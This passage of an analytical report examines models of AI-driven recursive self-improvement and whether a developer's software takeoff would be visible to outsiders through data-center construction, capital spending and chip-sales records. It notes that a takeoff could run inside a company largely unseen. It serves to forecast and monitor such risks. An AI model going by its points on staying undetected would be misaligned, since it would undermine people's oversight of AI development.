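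dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is labor, θ is a constant and φ is the same as 1 − β in Chan and colleagues' equation. Once AI can do the research, L consists of the human researchers plus as many AI researchers as the developer's compute can run, and that number grows with A. The function F combines compute and labor into research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

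The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. When σ = 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Whitfill and Wu then hold compute fixed and ask when A would grow explosively, meaning toward infinity in a finite time:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of adding researchers on fixed compute | Condition for an explosion | The same condition in terms of β |
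|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Research effort rises toward a ceiling | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| σ equal to 1 | Research effort keeps rising, but more slowly than labor | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| σ above 1 | Research effort eventually rises in proportion to labor | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β |

With σ above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as Chan and colleagues' r > 1. With σ below 1, an explosion can happen only if improvements become easier to find as software advances. In that case, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

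Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much labor and compute AI companies buy. When labor becomes more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift strongly toward compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

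They estimated the model in two ways. Using the raw quantity of compute, they got σ = 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

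The results disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Calculations cost far less than in 2014, and companies now buy many more of them per employee and spend a larger share of their budgets on compute, so they seem able to use compute in place of labor. But training runs grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so an experiment of nearly full size became more expensive, even compared with wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on such experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

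Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, although the calculation is supposed to measure how companies respond when that number changes. The fraction is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which means that its other research used about nine times as much as those runs. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be "badly wrong", in Whitfill and Wu's words.

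The high estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. They report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but a different price calculation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This may be an easier way to learn more.

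### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Even with σ below 1, progress could become much faster before it reached the ceiling. Epoch AI had argued that a software-driven takeoff would soon fizzle out if AI research resembled American manufacturing, where one study puts σ at 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how high the ceiling would be for different values, supposing an unlimited supply of AI researchers and today's compute:

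| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible software progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Davidson uses a related parameter, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, which this report converts to σ. The manufacturing figure gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace.

Davidson finds such a low ceiling hard to believe. It would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve even ten times faster, although they could remove every bug, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. His argument rests on intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a skeptic could accept the low ceiling. But Davidson is right that AI researchers can run a smaller experiment and extrapolate from it, an option with no equivalent in his example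 of washing-machine factories.

He also doubts that the economic estimates apply to a takeoff. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff could raise it by several orders of magnitude. They describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, and σ is closer to 1 over longer periods because firms reorganize production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganize their work in days or weeks.

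His most important reply is that the scarce input is experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu's second model implies that this doesn't help, because experiments have to keep up with the leading AI system, which benefits from the same efficiency. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of nearly full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress did not slow down.

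That answer is somewhat persuasive, because hiring more people could not have made up for the missing experiments if the two were strict complements. But the shortage has not been decisive so far in a period when total compute was growing, and we can't infer from that what would happen if total compute stopped growing and the number of researchers rose a thousandfold.

Much then depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant ability to extrapolate does not change the ceiling. But if automated researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, each unit of compute would yield more useful experiments and the ceiling would rise.

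Davidson estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a fixed stock of compute would barely slow the early stages of a takeoff but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (physical compute times software efficiency) by 100,000 in less than a year. That increase equals about five years of progress at recent rates. His estimate is somewhat more cautious than his later simulation with Houlden, in which compute puts no ceiling on progress.

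The ceilings in the table also depend on Davidson's less discussed assumption that compute and labor have equal weight. If compute's weight is two-thirds instead, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 times today's pace to about 8 times. If it is one-third, the ceiling rises to 243 times. A company already short of researchers would gain much more from automation than one already short of machines, and outsiders do not know which better describes the leading developers.

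### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to its own progress is already large enough to cause a takeoff. They test for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. This occurs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much software improves when research effort increases, how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

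They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. They set the effect of software on capability at 6.5, based on studies of how capability rises with compute. The product then exceeds 1 only if each additional point of capability raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived.

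On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues draw on the same work and judge that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which covers only the main phase of training. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as another estimate in their survey suggests, and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the present 9%. The inputs could also be wrong in the other direction. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore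 be growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what AI companies spend on running models for research.

An acceleration might also be real but brief. Suppose that the compute used for training is at first split equally between two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

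### When construction would still give notice

If labor can replace experiments and r stays above 1 on fixed hardware, a takeoff can continue without any construction. Construction would then give no warning even without the boom, because a developer with enough compute to start a takeoff would not need to build more. Leading developers may already have that much. Chan and colleagues think a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers if AI systems reached expert ability at today's running costs.

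The extra hardware would still speed up software progress. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, ten times as much compute doubles the pace at any given level of software, which leaves less time to react to any other warning signs.

If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, construction could still give warning before the later stages of a takeoff. The amount of warning depends on the ceiling on the pace of progress. The developer would have to expand almost at once if the ceiling were twice today's pace, but much of the danger could come before any expansion if it were 100 times today's pace. Capacity built in advance delays the need for new construction only if the developer uses it to run more experiments. If the developer uses it for larger training runs, each experiment needs more compute too, and the developer is again short of compute for experiments.

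Revenue might also help the loop become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. A software loop with 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself could be enough if these economic loops supplied the rest. Such a takeoff would involve a lot of construction, paid for by customers and investors, and would look to outsiders like a continuation of the boom.

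Watching the speed of progress would not remove the ambiguity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements start to amplify one another once feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. This amplification can start before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without it. There might be little sign in the economy either. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI improves rapidly at AI research but little at other work, so the takeoff is well under way inside a company before its customers notice anything unusual.

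## Construction records on how long a gigawatt takes

A developer that runs short of compute during a takeoff has to wait for new data centers, so how much warning outsiders get depends partly on how fast builders work. Epoch AI has reconstructed the histories of the largest American sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its first cluster running less than four months after work began, while Microsoft took almost three years on the first building of its Wisconsin campus.

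### How Epoch AI dates a building site

Epoch AI tracks three milestones in its analysis of build times. Construction starts when images or local permits show land clearing or building work. A site is first operational when there is evidence that it draws power, or when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. It reaches 1 GW on the first date when the whole campus has that much facility power.

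The date of the second milestone is the hardest to determine because the last months of work happen indoors. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and to install and connect the machines. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, the analysts wait for evidence of both before counting the building as operational.

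Low-resolution images, which arrive about every three days in clear weather, show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires high-resolution images, which are much rarer. The analysts also look at the vehicles on site. At one Texas site in September 2025, neatly parked cars beside the first building suggested that it was finished, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

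To estimate power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, measures it and applies two formulas:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power covers the servers and network equipment but not the cooling. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for everyone else.

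At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model came closer, giving between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI used the same figures to tune it. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 1 GW probably has between 0.7 and 1.4 GW.

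Analysts can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model doesn't work on them. Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

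An error in a site's estimated power also causes an error in the date it passes 1 GW. The date changes little if the site doubles its power in ten weeks, but the same error could move it by most of a year if the next building is ten months away.

### Times from ground-breaking to a gigawatt

The table shows the intervals between dates in Epoch AI's site records. IT power is converted to facility power using Epoch's usual ratios. Capacity at first power varies widely because some companies start with one building and others switch on several at once.

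| Site | First visible work | Time to first power | Time to 1 GW of facility power | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | April 2024 | 4 months (35 MW) | None planned | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | 8 months (239 MW) | 13 to 16 months | 946 or 1,246 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) | May 2024 | 16 months (103 MW) | 29 months (estimate) | 824 MW (estimate) |
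| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon and Anthropic) | February 2024 | 16 months (398 MW) | 25 months | 1,037 MW (estimate) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | 30 months (321 MW) | Not reached | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | 33 months (369 MW) | 43 to 58 months (projection) | 369 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | 36 months (projection) | 36 months (projection) | 0 MW |

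Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported nearly the same range as the time from construction to operation. Machines start running well before a campus reaches 1 GW, so anyone who reads the range as the time to operation will expect more warning than there is.

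Epoch AI opened the database on 4 November 2025, when five of the seven sites in the table already had power. For those five, the intervals measure how much warning a well-equipped observer could have had, which is more than most outsiders had.

### The two Colossus sites

xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the database's record of the site, the first sign of work is a new road on 24 April 2024. The site had 35 MW of IT power by 11 August and 139 MW, enough for 100,000 H100s, by 2 September. Those dates are 109 and 131 days after the road appeared, which fits the 122 days usually quoted for the project. So an observer had about three and a half months' notice before the first machines ran, and would have had to recognize a road beside an old factory as the start of one of the world's largest computing clusters. The site reached 340 MW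 in July 2025.

xAI's successor to Colossus took longer but is much bigger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, beside an existing building, to 28 February 2025. Data Center Map, an industry directory, dates xAI's purchase of the site to 7 March. By September, xAI had installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and placed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The turbines looked connected by 19 October, and Epoch AI counts the first 239 MW from that day, less than eight months after the clearing began. SpaceX later gave the size of this first cluster in a stock-market filing, which agreed with the estimate from the images.

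Growth then sped up. IT power rose from 490 MW on 6 April 2026 to 946 MW (about 1.3 GW of facility power) on 15 June, so the site's facility power passed 1 GW during those ten weeks. Epoch AI's figures for the latest IT capacity disagree. Its ranking of 6 November 2026 still lists 946 MW, while its database overview, which is probably more recent, lists 1,246 MW.

### Abilene and New Carlisle

The campus in Abilene was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips there, began delivering racks of them in June 2025, and the first building was in full operation around 26 September, 16 months after the clearing.

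A second building was running by December, and Epoch AI estimates that two more were running by May 2026. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came into use around 1 November, but Oracle has given no date for them. Six estimates of each building's facility power range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At 147 MW each, six buildings need 882 MW, so the campus passes 1 GW only when the last two are added.

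New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that land clearing began on 9 February 2024 and that seven buildings were operational by 23 June 2025. Epoch AI inferred the second date from roofs that had been in place for more than five months. On 17 October, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. The site therefore had its first power 16 months after clearing began by Epoch AI's estimate, and within 20 months at the latest. Five more buildings brought it to 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, which is just over 1 GW of facility power.

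DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a shorter timeline, in which construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. But satellites had recorded land clearing seven months before that start date. Companies and reporters who count from a later date make construction look quicker than it was and leave out the months when an observer could first have noticed it.

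An observer watching only Indiana would still have missed about half the project. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Rainier spans three states and that Anthropic was running its models on a million Trainium2 chips.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

The Georgia site gave the longest notice. QTS, a company that builds data centers and rents them out, unveiled it in August 2022 as "Project Excalibur", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). QTS had paid $154 million for 615 acres and discussed building up to 7 million square feet of data centers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* records land clearing from April 2023 and 321 MW in operation on 14 October 2025, more than three years after the announcement. Two more buildings raised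 the total to 636 MW in June 2026.

All of that notice concerned a building project by QTS, a landlord that rents to many kinds of company. ChatGPT did not exist in August 2022, and Epoch AI still lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as the likely users.

In Wisconsin, Microsoft took over land meant for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to Baxtel, a data-center directory. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first clearing to July 2023 and the first operation, at 369 MW, to 16 April 2026. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025, and by May 2026 it had regraded part of the site for a new nine-building design. Epoch AI expects a second building in February 2027, which would bring the site to about 0.9 to 1 GW of facility power, and the other nine in May 2028.

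### Hyperion, and a figure that is still a projection

Meta announced Hyperion on 4 December 2024, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Land clearing began 16 days later. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) found that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 more acres beside its original 2,250. Fortune's reporters saw work under way on the new land.

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 21 September 2026, lists Hyperion's current IT power as zero and projects 1,632 MW for the first quarter of 2028. In April 2026 two buildings had finished roofs, and cooling equipment was still being installed. By December 2026, Epoch AI expects new power stations to serve the site but no machines to be running. A press report of October 2026 cited Epoch AI's database as showing 1,632 MW already running, most likely because the reporter mistook the projection for the current figure.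 The ranking of 6 November also gives 1,632 MW as a projection for 2028, and another Epoch AI table includes Hyperion among future record-holders.

If the projection holds, outsiders will have had 37 months' notice of Hyperion, counted from its announcement. Meta says the cluster will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this will happen at the Louisiana site alone.

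### Epoch AI's lead times, tested against the record

In 2025, before most of these machines were running, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for compute at different scales of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
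| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Bigger projects take longer because they depend on slower suppliers. A company that wants a few thousand chips can find them on the market, but one that wants a million needs a new data-center campus. Beyond some scale, projects also need factories that don't exist yet.

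The two Colossus sites fit the rule surprisingly well. xAI had 100,000 H100s running at the first site after 131 days, and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s at the second after 472 days. The second site therefore took 341 days longer to reach eleven times as much compute. Two sites are weak evidence, but they share an owner and a way of working, so the comparison is fairer than most.

The rule does not hold across companies. Fairwater Wisconsin took about twice as long as Colossus 2 to reach less than half as much compute. The builder and its urgency evidently matter more than the size of the site. The table's range for very large data centers fits the records better. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, New Carlisle reached $34.5 billion after 25 months, Abilene $23.4 billion after 27 months and Fairwater Wisconsin $14 billion after 33 months. Colossus 2 was much faster than the range, reaching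 $35.8 billion in less than 16 months, and Fairwater Atlanta took slightly longer than the range. All of these times start at the first visible work, so the full lead time from the decision to build was longer.

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. By November 2025 it had moved the first phase to January 2028, and it has kept that date since. The earlier estimate may have used the completion date for the entire campus, since Blackridge Research expects a first phase of 1.5 GW to run in 2027 and construction of the whole site to end in 2030. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Meta is building faster than expected. It is too early to know whether either of Epoch's dates is right.

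The limit on near-instant renting has changed most. Epoch AI had estimated it at $30 million. In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which Epoch AI values at $12.9 billion, and expected to have the capacity within the month. A developer can therefore avoid the wait at a far larger scale than the table suggests, as long as someone else has already built the data center and is willing to give it up.

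Epoch AI also expected longer lead times to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, the date implied by the trend, to around 2035. Growth in the largest sites has not slowed so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth can continue at the same rate even if projects take longer, as long as investors order the next campus while the last is still under construction instead of waiting for its returns. Construction overlapped in this way on a small scale in Wisconsin, where the foundation of the second building was in place half a year before the first was running.

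### The measured times beside the 17-month takeoff

In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months. A developer that broke ground on a new campus on the first day, and built as fast as xAI did at Colossus 2, would have its first 239 MW after eight months, when progress was still less than twice its starting pace. It would pass 1 GW between the 13th and 16th months, when progress was three to six times its starting pace.

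At the pace of Abilene or New Carlisle, the first buildings would open in the 16th month, just before the deadline, and the campus would pass 1 GW eight to twelve months after it. Neither Fairwater site would have had any power by the deadline.

Data centers started during such a takeoff would thus contribute little to it unless the developer could build as fast as xAI. Buildings already under construction would contribute more, since Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a building with a roof is about five months from use. In December 2025, five buildings at New Carlisle were waiting for generators to be finished, and by March 2026 they had added 284 MW.

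A lot of capacity is already under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists five campuses that should each exceed 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, and it includes planned sites only once construction has started. A takeoff that began in late 2026 could use these campuses as they open, without anyone starting construction on a new site.

These records cover projects built by people. Epoch AI notes that governments could shorten lead times by spending heavily in advance. It adds that robots or AI-designed projects might shorten them further, but calls this very speculative. A government crash program would at least be hard to mistake for ordinary business.

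### What the images cannot show

Satellite images can show that someone is building a data center and roughly how large it is, but almost nothing about what the machines do. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic took over Colossus 1 at the beginning of June 2026, yet the only notable change since February in the 15 June image was some new solar panels beside the building. A developer could move its own chips from customers to automated research without even signing a lease.

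Epoch AI also estimates that these data centers use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Drone and thermal images sometimes help it establish that a building is running, but chips give off heat whether they are answering customers or testing ideas for the next model. A large site doesn't imply a large training run either, since several users can share it.

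Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it covers 45% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. It generally leaves out sites below about 100 MW, which are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute. Epoch found some of the large sites by luck or through journalists. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, then recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

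An early finish would be a useful sign of a takeoff only if schedules were normally reliable. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached; about 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
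| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not reached; about 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |

All five missed their dates within a year of the forecast. Some misses may come from revised power estimates rather than delays on site. Plans also change for commercial reasons after work has begun. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene. With errors this large, an observer could not tell whether a developer had gained three months with the help of its own AI or had just received its equipment on time.

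## Spending and supply records on what is committed and what arrives

Epoch AI's site records probably cover less than half of the world's working AI compute. Company accounts and chip sales cover much more of it, but they seldom show which building a chip goes into or when it starts running.

### Capital spending from 2024 to 2027

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of the four companies other than Oracle at about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% of their total for all of 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. Epoch AI reports that capex at the largest companies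 grew by 70% in 2025, which would put that year's total at roughly $425 billion.

The companies raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year (all figures are in billions of dollars):

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
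| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its forecast because other companies delivered capacity late. Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that Microsoft left it unchanged. The cut is more likely, because EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total of $720–740 billion, which adds up only with the lower Microsoft figure.

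None of the four seems to have given a number for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data-center companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

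Some of this money is not spent on AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. At Alphabet, about 65% of that quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) similarly puts chips at 60–70% of a data center's cost and power generation at about 7%.

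The parts that take years to build, the site and its power supply, cost much less than the machines. A company can prepare a site early for perhaps a third of the full price and decide later which chips to install. Most of the construction delay then passes before the company spends most of the money.

### What each kind of commitment binds a company to

An announcement does not commit a company to anything. An option gives the company the right to buy land, power or equipment later, and the company usually loses only a fee if it decides not to buy. A lease commits a tenant to pay rent, normally starting when the landlord hands over the building, so a late handover delays both the capacity and the rent. A purchase contract commits the buyer to pay for goods or services, but the cancellation terms are rarely public.

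Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion of obligations that included leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of its current capex. But they also cover energy and inventory, and Alphabet sells some of its AI hardware to other companies, so the total can't be converted into an amount of compute for Google.

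Meta has promised to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will rent the buildings under leases that start in 2028 and 2029. Meta's capex therefore leaves out most of the cost of two of its largest future sites, at least until the leases begin.

A contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. OpenAI has agreed to buy roughly $600 billion of compute over five years but has only about $130 billion available to spend, according to FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running*, a trader's commentary on the boom. The contracts average $120 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay, its suppliers could still finish many of the data centers and find other tenants. The industry's total compute can therefore be nearly certain even when one developer's share is in doubt.

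### How much compute the money has bought

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute from chip sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, its analysts start with the revenue the company reports each quarter for AI computing. They divide this revenue among chip models, using comments by Nvidia's executives, and then divide each share by an estimated price:

chips sold = (compute revenue × the model's share of revenue) / average price

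Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds different chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ because it also depends on memory and networking.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated the revenue from those chips at $126 billion, which implies about 5 million chips at that price or 4.2 million at $30,000. For the next generation, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million chips, while Huang reported 3 million. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about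 two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it, and it has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon's chips.

By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were working by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power needed for an earlier total of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 GW for the chips alone. Whole data centers need roughly twice as much power as their chips, so those running at the end of 2025 probably needed between 16 and 21 GW.

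The stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and is still growing almost as fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

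These two growth rates are consistent. If the total tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, the total would reach about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If installation delays stayed the same, about 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents would be working at the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the true number could easily be a third lower or 50% higher.

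### Announced, under construction and running

Announcements suggest much faster growth. FXStreet reported in September 2026 that the industry had announced 148 GW of large data centers since the start of 2024. Of that, 20.6 GW was under construction and 12.3 GW was running, which left about 115 GW, or 78%, with no building work. The figures seem to come from Sightline Climate, a research firm tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. They probably make the industry look less productive than it is, because FXStreet concedes that the list includes many speculative projects by developers who have never built anything, and that satellite images suggest more construction than the tracker records.

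The 12.3 GW understates the world's installed stock, because the tracker appears to leave out smaller sites and those announced before 2024. The gap can be estimated from chip sales. If the world's working stock of AI chips tripled to 16 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it grew by almost 11 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in the same year. At that ratio, the world needed about 10 GW of new capacity, but only close to 6 GW of the tracked projects came online that year. The remaining chips must have gone into sites that the tracker misses or into space that already existed.

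Of the 110 tracked projects due in 2025, 26% were delayed, and developers quietly changed the opening dates of another 10%. At the start of 2026, 11 of the 16 GW due that year had no visible construction, although such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. FXStreet cites an expectation that $150 billion to $200 billion of spending planned for 2026 will slip into the next two years. So far the companies' forecasts don't show a slip on that scale, since the total rose by at least $80 billion between January and October. But a company can keep spending on chips and equipment while its buildings fall behind, so construction delays and rising spending forecasts could coexist for a while.

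*Data center power* (McDonald, 2026), written for the investment company Janus Henderson, tried to separate real projects from speculative ones. McDonald used AI models to search company reports and government filings and found 259 American projects totaling 157.4 GW. He then looked for signed grid agreements, independent power supplies and physical signs of progress, such as equipment orders. From this evidence, he expects 84.7 GW by 2030, or 54% of the total.

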